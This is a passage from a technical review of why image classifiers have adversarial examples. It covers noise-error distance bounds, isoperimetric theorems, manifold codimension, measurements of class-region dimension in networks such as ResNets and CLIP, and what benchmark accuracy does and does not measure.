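A different approach takes a network's errors on noisy pictures as given and asks how close the nearest error ought to be. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, added Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value. If the boundary is flat, only the part of the noise that points straight at it matters. That part is a single bell-curve variable with standard deviation σ, whatever the number of dimensions. If the boundary is at distance d, noise crosses it with probability μ = Φ(−d/σ), where Φ is again the normal cumulative distribution function. Solving for d gives

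d = −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ)

For an error rate of 1%, the distance d to the nearest error is 2.33σ. The noise has a typical length of σ√D, which is 388σ for an ImageNet image. The nearest error is therefore about 167 times closer than a typical noisy image.

Real boundaries are curved, so Ford and colleagues checked the formula on several CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks. For each test picture, they found the σ at which 1% of noisy versions were misclassified, then used projected gradient descent to search for the nearest error. Most pictures fell close to the line the formula predicts. The adversarially trained network deviated most from the line, and its errors were farther away than predicted.

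The agreement is looser for single pictures. For one ImageNet picture of a panda, 0.1% of noisy versions with σ = 0.08 were classified as "miniature poodle". The formula predicts that the nearest image classified this way is at a distance of 0.246, and an attack found one at 0.189. But an attack that could aim for any wrong class found an error at 0.024, about a tenth of the predicted distance. So the formula gives a reasonable estimate of the distance to a class that already turns up in noise, but it can badly overestimate the distance to the nearest error of any kind.

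This geometry also helps explain why training on noisy pictures gave the network of Zhang and colleagues no protection against attacks. The network's average failure rate fell from 2.36% to 0.88%. For a single picture with a flat boundary, the same drop would move the boundary only about 20% farther away. Doubling the distance from 2.33σ to 4.66σ would require cutting the failure rate from 1% to about one in 600,000.

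Ford and colleagues also used the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which doesn't require a flat boundary. It shows that among all error sets with the same probability μ under Gaussian noise, a half-space (everything on one side of a flat boundary) is farthest from typical noisy pictures. The median distance from a noisy picture to the nearest error is therefore at most −σΦ⁻¹(μ) for every classifier. The five models they tested were already close to this limit. Unlike the formula for d, however, the limit applies to distances from noisy pictures, and clean pictures could be farther from any error. Neither result explains why networks make errors in noise.

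### Two concentric spheres

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, studied a problem simple enough to analyse exactly. A classifier has to tell which of two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions a point is on. The spheres have radii of 1 and 1.3, and half the points are on each. Measuring a point's distance from the centre always gives the right answer.

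They trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,000 units on 50 million random points, and it made no errors on 10 million new points from each sphere. They then used projected gradient descent to search for errors, starting from random points on the inner sphere and returning each point to radius 1 after every step so that it stayed within the data distribution. The errors they found were on average 0.18 from the starting points, while the closest pair among 10,000 random points on the inner sphere were 1.25 apart.

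An isoperimetric inequality explains how such rare errors can be so close. Nearly all the surface of a high-dimensional sphere lies near its equator, whichever pole one chooses. The error set that stays farthest from a typical point is a cap around one pole, but even a cap with a tiny share of the surface has to reach down almost to the equator, where most points are. In n dimensions, an error rate of μ on the inner sphere therefore limits the average distance to the nearest error to about

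Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) / √n

With n = 500, an error rate of 1% limits the average distance to about 0.10, and an error rate of one in 10 million still limits it to about 0.23. The trained networks whose error rates Gilmer and colleagues could measure ranged from a very simple design to an eight-layer network with 29 million weights, and all of them were close to the limit.

Only a classifier with no errors at all escapes, and training can produce one. Gilmer and colleagues built a simpler network whose boundary is always an ellipsoid:

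α₁z₁² + α₂z₂² + … + α₅₀₀z₅₀₀² = 1

The z's are the coordinates of a point after a rotation. The ellipsoid separates the spheres perfectly if every α is between 1/1.3² (about 0.59) and 1. When the network was trained on an unlimited supply of points, all 500 α's fell in this range and it had no adversarial examples. With one million training points, 325 of the 500 fell outside the range, but the network's estimated error rate was still only about 10^−20. The α's that are too large and those that are too small cancel out in the sum on a typical point, though an attacker can find a point where they don't.

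In another run, the network started at a perfect solution and training continued from there. The average loss on test data kept falling, but after 1,000 steps the attack could find errors again. Ordinary training rewards a lower average loss, and a rare error adds almost nothing to that average.

The limit on distance depends on the data being spread evenly over a sphere, but images are not distributed that way. On MNIST, Gilmer and colleagues constructed an artificial error set that contains 1% of the digits but is on average 6.59 away from a digit. A standard convolutional network with a 0.7% error rate had errors at an average distance of 1.3. So geometry does not prevent an MNIST classifier with about the same accuracy from being roughly five times as robust.

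### Theorems about every classifier

Two theorems from 2018 extend this kind of reasoning beyond spheres, under different assumptions about where images lie. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, considered the whole input space, a cube in which every pixel value runs from 0 to 1. They assumed that a classifier gives every point in the cube a label, and that pictures of class c follow a probability density that never exceeds some number U. A density of 1 everywhere would mean that the class is spread evenly over the cube, like static. If the classifier assigns at most half the cube to class c, a random picture from that class is either misclassified already or within an L2 distance ε of a point with a different label, with probability at least

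1 − U · e^(−2πε²) / (2πε)

The proof relies on how fast sets grow in high dimensions. The points labelled something other than c fill at least half the cube, and expanding that set to include every point within ε of it covers nearly the whole cube. At ε = 1, only about 0.03% of the cube remains outside the expanded set, even though the corners of a CIFAR-10 cube are up to 55 apart. Because the density is at most U, few images can lie in that remaining region.

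The guarantee then depends on U. If the pictures of one class fill a smaller cube with sides half as long, U equals 2^3,072 in 3,072 dimensions, and the formula gives no guarantee until ε reaches about 18. This is 37 times the usual L2 limit for CIFAR-10 and is equivalent to changing every pixel value by a third of its range. Real photographs are likely to be far more concentrated than this example assumes.

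Shafahi and colleagues acknowledge this escape and others. A classifier that can answer "don't know" might label only a small part of the cube, although an attacker could then push pictures into the unlabelled part. They also tested whether higher dimension itself makes classifiers easier to fool, by replacing each MNIST pixel with a block of identical pixels. Ordinary networks became much easier to fool as the pictures grew, but the limit on all classifiers does not get tighter. Doubling the width and height doubles the picture's L2 norm, and they proved that it also exactly doubles the perturbation at the limit. Adversarially trained networks followed this rule closely, so the extra fragility of the ordinary ones came from their training.

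CIFAR-10 images have almost the same number of dimensions as MNIST digits enlarged to 56 × 56 (3,072 and 3,136), yet networks trained on CIFAR-10 were far easier to fool, with or without adversarial training. Shafahi and colleagues attribute this to the greater variety of CIFAR-10 images. They conclude that whether adversarial examples are inevitable is an ill-posed question, because the answer depends on the data, the attacker's strength and the measure of distance.

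Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, made an assumption that sounds closer to real images. They supposed that every picture comes from a generator g, a function that turns a list z of d random bell-curve numbers into an image. They also supposed that g is smooth, so that moving z by some distance moves the image by at most L times that distance. If no class contains more than half of the pictures, then for any classifier the share of pictures whose label changes within a distance η is at least

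1 − √(π/2) · e^(−(η/L)²/2)

For η = 2L this comes to 83%. If the images are scaled so that their average norm matches that of z, their average norm is about √d. A perturbation of size 2L is then 2L/√d of a typical image's norm. With L = 1, that is 20% for d = 100 and 2% for d = 10,000. The perturbed image is also an output of the generator, so it looks as natural as any other output.

Fawzi and colleagues estimated the limit for CIFAR-10 with a generator that uses 100 random numbers. They calculated that any classifier would change its label on a quarter of pictures under perturbations of 10% of the picture's norm or less. An ordinary network did so under perturbations of 0.02% or less, 500 times below the limit. The figure for an adversarially trained network was 0.2%, so the theorem leaves almost all of the vulnerability of actual networks unexplained.

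In both theorems, any change of label also counts as an adversarial example, even if the new label is correct because the perturbation really turned an image of a cat into one of a dog.

### Why a more robust classifier could exist

The inequalities behind these theorems rely on most points of a class lying near its edge. *A Simple Explanation for the Existence of Adversarial Examples* (2019) objects that this is true of typical points in a high-dimensional region, and that natural images may not be typical. If they lie near the centre of their class, far from any boundary, the reasoning does not apply to them.

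Evidence suggests that image classes are far enough apart for a classifier to be both accurate and robust. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) reports that in four image datasets, the distance between pictures of different classes was much larger than the perturbations researchers usually test. If any two pictures from different classes are at least 2r apart, giving each input the label of the nearest possible picture is accurate, and robust to changes smaller than r. Moving a cat picture by less than r leaves it less than r from the original and more than r from every picture of anything else, so its label cannot change.

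The rule needs access to every picture that could belong to a class, but developers have only a sample, in which the training picture nearest to a new cat picture may well be a dog. The separation therefore proves that a robust classifier exists without showing how to find one. Goodfellow and colleagues had drawn the same distinction for networks. A large enough network can represent a function that stays constant around every training picture, but ordinary training does not require it to learn such a function.

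*Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) gives a proof of how wide the gap between existing and being learnable can be. It describes a family of two-class problems with three properties:

- For every problem in the family, some classifier has 100% robust accuracy.
- One learning method always finds a linear classifier with 100% accuracy on unmodified data.
- Every learning method, averaged over the family and over random training samples, ends up with a robust accuracy below 51%.

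In each of these problems, the sign of a single coordinate gives the correct label, so high clean accuracy is easy to reach. But a classifier that relies on that coordinate alone cannot be robust on average, because that would contradict the third property. The theorem does not establish that photographs resemble these constructed problems. It does show that a robust classifier may not be learnable even when one exists and high clean accuracy is easy to reach.

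Human vision is the other reason to doubt that the problem is unavoidable. A theorem about every classifier also applies to people if they label the same pictures. Fawzi and colleagues argue that if only large perturbations can fool people, then no generator that is both very smooth and very high-dimensional can describe natural images, and their theorem's strictest limits do not apply. Experiments must determine how robust people are, but as long as people withstand perturbations that fool networks, geometry alone cannot explain the networks' failures.

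### Directions that training leaves alone

The remaining explanation combines high dimension with a gap in the training data. *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (2018) starts from the common view that natural images lie on or near a manifold, a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than the input space. The difference in dimension is called the codimension. A network learns to label points on the surface correctly, but it has no training examples just off the surface. The higher the codimension, the more directions lead off the surface, and the more ways an attacker has to build a perturbation.

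For example, greyscale photographs saved as colour files at CIFAR-10 size leave 2,048 of the 3,072 dimensions unused. The unused dimensions correspond to tints. Suppose a developer trains a linear classifier on these photographs by gradient descent, starting from small random weights. Each training step adds a multiple of a greyscale picture to the weights, so a pixel's red, green and blue weights all change by the same amount, and the differences between them keep their random starting values. These differences don't affect the classifier's output on greyscale pictures, so testing on such pictures can't detect them.

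An attacker can use all the unused dimensions at once. If the starting weights have a standard deviation of s, the leftover part of the weights has a length of about s√2,048, or 45s, and a tint of L2 size ε that lines up with it moves the score by about 45sε. With only 20 unused dimensions, the shift would be about 4.5sε. A faint tint would not change the label a person gives the image. A penalty on large weights would shrink the leftover part, which fits the effect of regularisation that Tanay and Griffin observed.

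Photographs do not lie on a flat surface like this, and the directions in which they vary less may still help predict the label. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar et al., 2019) argues that the patterns an attacker exploits often predict the label in natural data. If so, the network learned its sensitivity to these patterns at least partly from the data, rather than only retaining it from its random initial weights.

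The measurements of Fawzi and colleagues fit the off-surface account well. Besides unrestricted attacks, they ran attacks that had to stay among the generator's own images:

| CIFAR-10 network | Nearest label change among generated images | Nearest label change anywhere |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Wide ResNet | 0.59% | 0.02% |
| Adversarially trained Wide ResNet | 0.83% | 0.20% |

Each figure is the distance, as a share of the average picture's norm, within which a quarter of pictures had a label change. For the ordinary network, allowing changes off the surface brought the nearest label change about 30 times closer. Adversarial training moved the nearest label change ten times farther away when changes off the surface were allowed, but only 1.4 times farther when they were not. This is roughly what we would expect if adversarial training mainly corrects the boundary off the surface.

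In principle, a program could reduce these errors by replacing each input with the nearest image the generator can make and classifying that instead. Fawzi and colleagues proved that the nearest input with a different label would then be at least half as far away as the nearest one the generator can make. This is hard to do well in practice, and Shafahi and colleagues note that attackers had already broken several defences that cleaned up pictures with a generative model.

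Networks also make errors on the manifold itself. *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) confirmed that ordinary adversarial examples leave the manifold, then searched along it and found adversarial examples there too. Networks that resisted these on-manifold attacks also did better on new test pictures, and training on such examples improved test accuracy. This suggests that on-manifold adversarial examples are ordinary mistakes found by deliberate search, of the kind that a large enough test set would eventually contain.

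Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, came to a similar view using an artificial visual task with a known class boundary and training that approximated unlimited data. The network's test errors were mostly near the true boundary, on pictures that people would also find hard, but an attacker could find obvious mistakes almost everywhere. Restricting the attack to the manifold removed 90% of the adversarial errors, and most of the rest were near the true boundary. Training with Gaussian noise, which thickens the manifold, had a similar effect.

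The concentric spheres show that codimension cannot fully explain adversarial errors. A sphere in 500 dimensions is a 499-dimensional surface, so only one direction leads off it, yet the attack found errors on the sphere itself. In both cases, ordinary training left the boundary wrong in places that random test data almost never reach.

Nobody has an exact description of the surface for photographs. *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* and Fawzi and colleagues both relied on generators trained to imitate the data, so an image that counts as off the surface may only be one that the generator cannot produce. *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (2021) adds that the main studies of errors off the surface used synthetic data and small collections of digits, clothing or faces. The split between errors on and off the surface is therefore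 much better established for these datasets than for ImageNet.

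## The full set of inputs that a model assigns to a class

The first premise of the argument about benchmarks covers every input that a network would confidently classify as a cat, including inputs that look nothing like a photograph. Nobody can list these inputs, but two teams with some members in common have estimated how many dimensions the set extends in. For ordinary networks, both teams' estimates were nearly as high as the number of dimensions in the input space. What this implies about the size of the set depends on what the estimates measure.

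### Defining the region

The class region of a class c is the set of all inputs to which a network gives that class with confidence above a threshold p₀:

R_c = { x in [0, 1]^D : p(c | x) > p₀ }

The set of inputs that a model assigns to a class has D dimensions by the textbook definition (unless it is empty), where D is the number of pixel values, as does the set of adversarial examples around one picture. Some papers call the set of inputs in a class a class manifold or perceptual manifold, but it is not a thin surface like the manifold of natural images. An estimate below D is an effective dimension, which counts only the directions in which the set extends far by some chosen measure.

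The definition also limits how much volume the regions can fill. The probabilities for an input add up to 1, so two classes cannot both be above 50%, and regions with a threshold of 50% or more never overlap. The average region therefore fills at most a tenth of the input space for a CIFAR-10 network, which has ten classes, and at most a thousandth for a network with ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

### Cutting through the input space at random

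In three-dimensional space, a random infinite line almost always meets a given infinite plane, but two random lines almost always miss each other. In D dimensions, two random flat sets of dimensions a and b generally meet if a + b is at least D. So if random slices of dimension d reliably meet a flat set, that set must have at least D − d dimensions.

Fort, Cubuk and colleagues (2022), in *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?*, turned this rule into a measurement:

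1. Take a training picture of some other class, and choose d random perpendicular directions through the input space.
2. Use gradient descent to change the picture along those directions only, until the network's confidence in the target class is as high as possible.
3. Repeat this ten times for each of many values of d, and fit a curve to find d*, the value at which the confidence reaches 50%.

The region's estimated dimension is D − d*. For example, if slices of 50 dimensions are enough on CIFAR-10, the estimate is 3,022. An optimiser can miss a region that a slice crosses, which makes d* too high and the estimate too low.

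Class regions are neither flat nor endless, so Fort and colleagues needed a theorem that covers other shapes. They used Gordon's escape through a mesh theorem, which depends on how wide the region looks from the starting picture. Project the region onto a sphere of radius 1 around that picture, and call the projection S. Its Gaussian width is

w(S) = E[ max over x in S of g · x ]

where g is a list of D random bell-curve numbers and E is the average over many such lists. The theorem shows that a random slice will probably miss the region if D − d is well above w(S)². The squared width therefore plays the part of the dimension, and for a flat set the two agree. For a ball whose radius is half the distance from the starting picture to its centre, w(S)² is about D/4, or 768 on CIFAR-10, although the ball has 3,072 dimensions in the textbook sense. A bigger or closer ball would score higher.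 The slice method thus measures something like apparent size, the way a nearby coin can cover more of the view than a distant house.

For a small ResNet with more than 90% test accuracy on CIFAR-10, every class region had an estimated dimension above 3,000, out of a maximum of 3,072. Changing an image along fewer than 72 random directions was enough to make the network assign it to any chosen class. A second network, trained from new random weights, gave consistent results. The estimates were also close to the maximum for a vision transformer, which has a very different design.

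Godfrey and colleagues attacked random subsets of pixels, whereas the slices of Fort and colleagues can change all the pixel values together, by any amount. Fort and colleagues also defined the region over all real numbers, so the inputs they found could have pixel values below 0 or above 1. Their result therefore concerns where a network is confident across a very large space, rather than adversarial examples within 8/255 of a photograph.

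### Sampling the region from noise

Salvatore and colleagues collected images from the region and measured how they spread out. Each run started from uniform random static. A program repeatedly moved the pixel values in the direction that most increased ln p(c | x), reset any value that left the range from 0 to 1, and stopped once the confidence exceeded 90%. The team used up to a million samples per class to estimate the region's dimension in two ways.

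The participation ratio measures how evenly the samples vary in different directions. A program first finds the perpendicular directions along which the samples vary independently, and the variance λⱼ along each. The ratio is

PR = (Σ λⱼ)² / Σ λⱼ²

For pictures with only three pixel values, variances of 1, 1 and 1 give 3²/3 = 3. Variances of 1, 1 and 0 give 2, and variances of 10, 1 and 1 give 144/102, or about 1.4, because one direction has most of the variance. The ratio is always between 1 and the number of pixel values.

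A set can have a high participation ratio without being solid. For example, six isolated points in three-dimensional space, one step forwards and one step back along each axis, have the same variance in all three directions. Their participation ratio is therefore 3, although the set has dimension zero.

The two-nearest-neighbour estimate looks at a much smaller scale. For each sample, let r₁ be the distance to the nearest other sample, r₂ the distance to the second nearest, and μ = r₂/r₁. Suppose the samples lie evenly on a d-dimensional set. The nearest neighbour is then equally likely to be anywhere in the d-dimensional ball of radius r₂. The ratio exceeds μ only if that neighbour is within r₂/μ, a smaller ball with a share μ^(−d) of the volume, so

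P(ratio > μ) = μ^(−d)

On a line, where d is 1, half the samples have a ratio above 2. If half the samples instead have a ratio above 1.035, d is ln 2 / ln 1.035, or about 20. Salvatore and colleagues fit d to the ratios of all their samples.

Distances become hard to tell apart in high dimensions, and the number of samples the method needs grows exponentially with d. With too few samples, the estimate is too low. The estimates for the networks' class regions were still rising with the logarithm of the sample count at one million samples, so Salvatore and colleagues treat them as lower bounds.

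### Nearly every direction counts

The standard CIFAR-10 network had a participation ratio of about 3,060 for its class regions, compared with about 10 for the photographs in each class. The two-nearest-neighbour estimates were at least 500 for the regions and about 20 for the photographs. Salvatore and colleagues found similar gaps in larger networks:

| Model and input | Pixel values | Participation ratio of class region | Participation ratio of photographs |
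|---|---|---|---|
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | about 3,060 | about 10 |
| CLIP, "a photo of a cat", small input | 3,072 | 2,650 | 10 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 150,528 | over 130,000 | about 20 |
| CLIP, scenes such as bedrooms, full-size input | 150,528 | over 135,000 | about 20 |

CLIP is a model trained to match pictures with captions. It has no fixed list of classes, so the team defined the region for a caption as all pictures whose internal representation has a cosine similarity of at least 0.6 with the caption's. Cosine similarity measures how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction, with a maximum of 1. Photographs that match a short caption typically score only about 0.3, and white noise scores about 0.25, so an ordinary photograph of a cat falls outside CLIP's cat region under this definition.

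The team also gave CLIP a caption of random letters. The region for this caption had about the same dimension as the regions for real captions, and samples from both kinds of region looked like noise. The high dimension evidently has little to do with the concept of a bedroom. Gradient ascent can adjust so many pixel values that it can push CLIP's representation towards almost any target, including one that no photograph matches.

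The participation ratio for natural photographs also needs checking, because Fort and colleagues reported about 260 for single classes of CIFAR-10, compared with about 10 in the later paper. The smaller number is more credible, because Fort and colleagues also found that about 98 directions account for 90% of the variance in a class. The sum of the squared variances, which is the formula's denominator, is smallest when those 98 directions share the 90% equally, and even then the ratio is at most 98/0.9², or about 121. The ratio of 260 must therefore come from a different calculation.

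### Robust networks have smaller regions

If a large class region makes a network easy to attack, networks that resist attacks should have smaller regions. Salvatore and colleagues tested this on 18 CIFAR-10 networks from the RobustBench collection. Networks with higher robust accuracy tended to have regions of lower dimension, although nobody had trained them to reduce it. For the most robust networks, the dimension was about 250 by participation ratio and about 150 by the two-nearest-neighbour estimate. For the network with the highest robust accuracy on RobustBench (73.71%), the program could not raise the confidence in "horse" above 90% from a static starting picture. Robust ImageNet models followed the same trend, with a confidence threshold of 80% instead of 90%.

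The team also looked at individual samples from three networks with different robust accuracies. At 43.21%, participation ratios ranged from 1,397 for dogs to 3,016 for frogs, and the samples were unrecognisable. At 60.04%, samples of dogs (ratio 307) and horses (289) were recognisable. At 71.07%, samples of horses (140), dogs (133) and deer (80) were recognisable. The researchers judged the pictures themselves and did not test other viewers. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) addresses the separate question of whether robust models sort images as people do, and concludes that they do not.

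Having fewer dimensions does not make a region resemble the set of natural photographs. Clouds of cat pictures and of meaningless patterns can both have a participation ratio of 10. Salvatore and colleagues compared the directions in which samples and photographs vary most, and even for the most robust networks these matched only slightly better than chance. The samples became smoother, with more variation in broad patterns and less in fine grain, but did not reach the balance found in photographs.

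Part of the trend towards lower dimension may come from differences in confidence rather than robustness. When robust networks label CIFAR-10 test pictures correctly, they are typically only 60–70% confident, while standard networks are often at least 95% confident. A 90% confidence threshold therefore excludes most of the pictures that robust networks label correctly but includes many of those that standard networks do.

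Developers can shrink a class region as much as they like without making the network any harder to fool, by scaling down the scores that go into the softmax, the network's last step. Suppose a ten-class network scores a picture 5 points higher for "cat" than for each of the other classes. The softmax turns this lead into 94% confidence. If a developer halves all the scores, the lead falls to 2.5 and the confidence to 58%, which is too low for the picture to stay in the cat region. Halving the scores doesn't change their order for any input, so the network gives every picture the same label as before and has the same robust accuracy.

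Conversely, a network could have high robust accuracy and still confidently label most static, which would give its class regions a very high dimension. This is possible because robust accuracy doesn't measure how a network treats inputs far from the test pictures. The network with 43.21% robust accuracy is a partial example, since its frog region is almost as high-dimensional as a standard network's. The correlation across the 18 networks supports the claim that current methods of making networks robust also tend to reduce the dimension. Salvatore and colleagues' stronger claim, that robustness requires a low-dimensional region, goes beyond this evidence.

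### From dimension to distance

Salvatore and colleagues explain the connection with a toy model. They replace the class region with a filled ellipsoid, a stretched ball, that extends in d of the D dimensions and has its centre at a random point in the input space. For a random picture, they estimate the average squared distance to the ellipsoid as

(D − d)/6 + max{0, √(d/6) − R}²

where R is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's radii (square them, take the average, then take the square root). The first term covers the directions in which the ellipsoid has no extent. Two random numbers between 0 and 1 have an average squared difference of 1/6, and there are D − d such directions. The second term covers the other d directions, where the picture is typically √(d/6) from the centre and has to travel only as far as the ellipsoid's surface.

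The team drew the radii evenly from 6 to 30, which makes R about 19.3. With d = 20 in the 3,072 dimensions of CIFAR-10, the first term is 3,052/6, or about 509. The second is zero because √(20/6), about 1.8, is less than R. With d = 3,060, the first term falls to 2 and the second is (22.6 − 19.3)², or about 11, for a total of about 13.

Their simulation gave a squared distance of about 50 for an ellipsoid with all 3,072 dimensions, which differs from the formula's answer. The formula treats the ellipsoid as a sphere of radius R, but a random picture lies furthest outside the ellipsoid along its shortest axes, where the sphere is much too wide. Solving for the nearest point on the ellipsoid gives about 52, so the simulation is right and the formula's answer is about four times too low.

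The squared distance still drops tenfold as the dimension rises, but not far enough to explain adversarial examples. A squared distance of 50 is an L2 distance of about 7.1, which is 14 times the usual L2 limit for CIFAR-10. Changing every pixel value by 33/255, four times the usual L∞ limit, would produce the same distance.

The result also depends on the ellipsoid being large. A ball of radius 1 spans all 3,072 dimensions, but its average squared distance from a random picture is about 468, almost as large as the 20-dimensional ellipsoid's. A high-dimensional region is close to random pictures only if it also extends far along those dimensions.

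The measurements on real networks are more persuasive than the toy model. For each of their networks, Salvatore and colleagues recorded how far the program moved a picture of static to reach a class region. The average squared distance was close to zero for the networks with the highest-dimensional regions and about 600 for those with the lowest. Two independent pictures of static are about 512 apart by the same measure. The distances are upper limits, because the program might have missed a closer picture in the region. Starting from photographs of other classes gave slightly shorter distances that rose and fell with the distances from static. A standard network's class regions therefore pass very close to almost any picture, whether it is a photograph or static.

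### Does a high dimension mean a vast region?

Salvatore and colleagues infer that networks confidently assign to a concept exponentially many inputs that people would not. They reason that volume typically grows exponentially with dimension. If a solid set extends across ten distinguishable steps in each of d directions, it contains about 10^d distinguishable pictures. A standard network's cat region would then contain about 10^3,060 pictures, and the set of cat photographs only about 10^10. This comparison holds only if the network's region is solid, which the participation ratio cannot establish.

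Suppose a network labels pictures by their position along a single direction in the input space, and its cat region is a flat slab 0.001 thick through the middle. Random static pictures have a standard deviation of only about 0.29 along that direction, so nearly every one is a short step from the slab. Sampling the slab from static would give a participation ratio of about 3,071, because the samples would keep their full spread in every other direction. Yet the slab fills only about 0.14% of the input space, and making it a million times thinner would leave the ratio unchanged.

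The slice method cannot measure volume either, because almost any random line crosses the slab. Regions of different classes do not overlap, so the standard network's ten regions can each fill at most a tenth of the input space on average, even though all ten had participation ratios near 3,060. Every region can still lie close to every picture, much as every point on a finely striped flag is close to every colour.

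Salvatore and colleagues estimated the region's volume to set the size of the ellipsoid in their toy model, and they treated the region as an ellipsoid to do so. The radii of 6 to 30 that they chose to match this estimate give a volume more than 10^270 times that of the entire input space, because most of such an ellipsoid lies outside the permitted range of pixel values. Fitting an ellipsoid to the spread of the samples is therefore not a useful way to estimate the region's volume.

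#### Starting from static

Starting from static raises another problem. Static varies equally in all directions, and the program barely changed it before a standard network became confident, so the samples kept the spread of the original static. With N samples, pure static has an expected participation ratio of about D/(1 + D/N), slightly below D, because chance makes some measured variances larger than others. With a million samples, this is about 3,063 at CIFAR-10 size and 130,800 at ImageNet size, almost exactly what Salvatore and colleagues found for the Wide ResNet and ResNet-50. By a rougher calculation, pure static would also score close to 500 on the two-nearest-neighbour estimate.

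The participation ratio would have been about 3 if the program had started from pictures of a single plain colour, which vary in only three ways, and had changed them as little as it changed the actual starting pictures. The samples also come from the edge of the region, because the program stopped as soon as it crossed the threshold. They show where the region comes near the starting pictures, and other starting pictures could lead to other parts of it.

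Even so, the measurement depends on the network. The same procedure moved static a long way in the most robust networks but produced ratios of about 250, so starting from static does not guarantee a high ratio. The slice method starts from training photographs instead and counts the random directions needed to reach the region. The spread of the starting pictures does not enter the estimate, and Fort and colleagues found that choosing them from other distributions made no difference. Their figure of more than 3,000 is independent evidence that the high dimension of ordinary class regions is not just an effect of starting from static.

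#### What people would call a cat

Both papers measured the dimension of collections of photographs, so neither shows how a model's class region compares with its human counterpart. The human counterpart is every picture that a person would confidently call a cat, and most of those are not photographs anyone has taken. About 10^3,780 pictures lie within 8/255 of a single CIFAR-10 photograph of a cat, and people would presumably call nearly all of them cats. By the textbook definition, the human set is also full-dimensional.

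Larger changes also raise the effective dimension. If a CIFAR-10 photograph of a cat were pasted into the middle of an ImageNet-size image and the rest filled with static, a person would still see a small cat surrounded by noise. If the pixel values in the photographs have a standard deviation of about 0.25, the participation ratio of a collection of such images is about 33,000. That is well below the 130,000 of a standard ResNet-50, but more than a thousand times the figure for ordinary photographs. Depending on the question, a person might reasonably describe such an image as mostly static, so a fair comparison has to ask people and networks the same question about the same inputs.

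The claim of exponentially many inputs is correct as a count. Suppose that one picture of static lies in a network's cat region and stays there however its pixel values change, as long as each changes by at most one step out of 255. The region then contains more than 10^1,465 other pictures of static, none of which people would call a cat. This is enough for the first premise of the argument about benchmarks, but it doesn't show that the network's cat region is exponentially larger than the set of pictures people would call cats, because nobody has measured that set in the same way.

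### Why better networks can have larger or smaller regions

The two papers seem to disagree about whether more robust networks have higher-dimensional regions. Fort and colleagues found that they do, whereas Salvatore and colleagues found the opposite. In Fort and colleagues' experiments, the estimated dimension rose with almost everything that improves a network, including wider layers and more training pictures, from 250 up to the full 50,000. Networks trained on randomly shuffled labels, which cannot label new pictures correctly, had lower-dimensional regions than networks trained on real labels. During training, the dimension first fell and then rose.

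The word "robust" refers to different tests in the two papers. Fort and colleagues tested accuracy under random noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 and under 15 common kinds of corruption, while Salvatore and colleagues tested it under deliberate attack. Zhang and colleagues showed that training can make a network more resistant to noise without preventing attacks from reducing its accuracy to zero.

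The networks also differed. For the robustness tests, Fort and colleagues trained Wide ResNets of 11 widths, each from 15 sets of starting weights, using ordinary data augmentation (altered copies of the training pictures). The later paper's networks came from a leaderboard where most entries use adversarial training. Among ordinary networks, better training may extend the high-confidence regions across more of the input space, while adversarial training shrinks them.

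The two studies also used different thresholds and estimators. Fort and colleagues mostly used a confidence threshold of 50%, which a typical robust network exceeds on the photographs it labels correctly, and measured how easily random slices reach the region. Salvatore and colleagues used a threshold of 90% and measured the spread of samples. Both estimators would give about 3,071 for the slab. For the ball whose radius is half the distance to its centre, slices would give an effective dimension of 768, while samples that fill the ball evenly would give a participation ratio of 3,072. Running both methods on the same networks, with thresholds matched to each network's usual confidence, would show how much of the disagreement comes from the measurements.

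In contrast to the rest of their results, Fort and colleagues found that averaging the probabilities of several separately trained networks improved accuracy but lowered the dimension. The average is high only where most of the networks give the same class a high probability, so the combined region is roughly the overlap of their separate regions. For small groups of networks, the number of dimensions a random slice needed to reach the combined region grew roughly in proportion to the number of networks. For example, if slices of 20 dimensions reach each network's region, slices of about 60 are needed for three networks together. The networks assign the same labels to most photographs but give confident labels to different parts of the rest of the input space, so averaging removes many confident labels there with little loss of accuracy on the benchmark.

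## What benchmark accuracy measures and how a model can earn it

Benchmark accuracy is an average over one kind of picture, usually photographs. Benchmarks contain hardly any of the strange inputs that networks label with confidence, and a model can reach high accuracy without using the cues people use.

### An average over one source of pictures

Suppose that labelled pictures come from some source D, such as the photographs that people upload to a sharing site. The accuracy of a classifier f is the probability that it gives the correct label y to a picture x from that source:

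A(f) = P( f(x) = y ), with (x, y) drawn from D

Each picture counts in proportion to how often the source D produces it. If D never produces static, a network could label all static "lion" without losing any accuracy.

Nobody has a complete description of D, so testers take n labelled pictures and report the share that the model gets right. If the pictures are independent draws from D and the developers did not tune the model on them, the standard error of that share is

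√( A(1 − A) / n )

Most papers score models on ImageNet's public validation set, which has 50,000 pictures. At 90% accuracy the standard error is 0.13 points, so the true accuracy is very probably between 89.7% and 90.3%.

If a model makes no errors, the formula gives a standard error of zero, which is too optimistic. A model with an error rate of μ classifies n pictures without an error with probability (1 − μ)^n, which falls below 5% once μ exceeds about 3/n. After a perfect score on 50,000 pictures, we could be 95% confident that the error rate is below 6 in 100,000. Gilmer and colleagues tested a network on 20 million sphere points and found no errors, so by the same rule its error rate was below 1.5 in 10 million. An attack still found errors close to typical points.

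A larger test set gives a more precise estimate of accuracy, but only for inputs drawn from D. If a classifier's labels are changed on every input that D never produces, its score stays the same on every test set drawn from D, however large. There are about 10^362,507 possible pictures of standard ImageNet size. Even if D could produce 10^100,000 of them, two classifiers could agree on all of those and still disagree on all but about one in 10^262,507 of the possible pictures.

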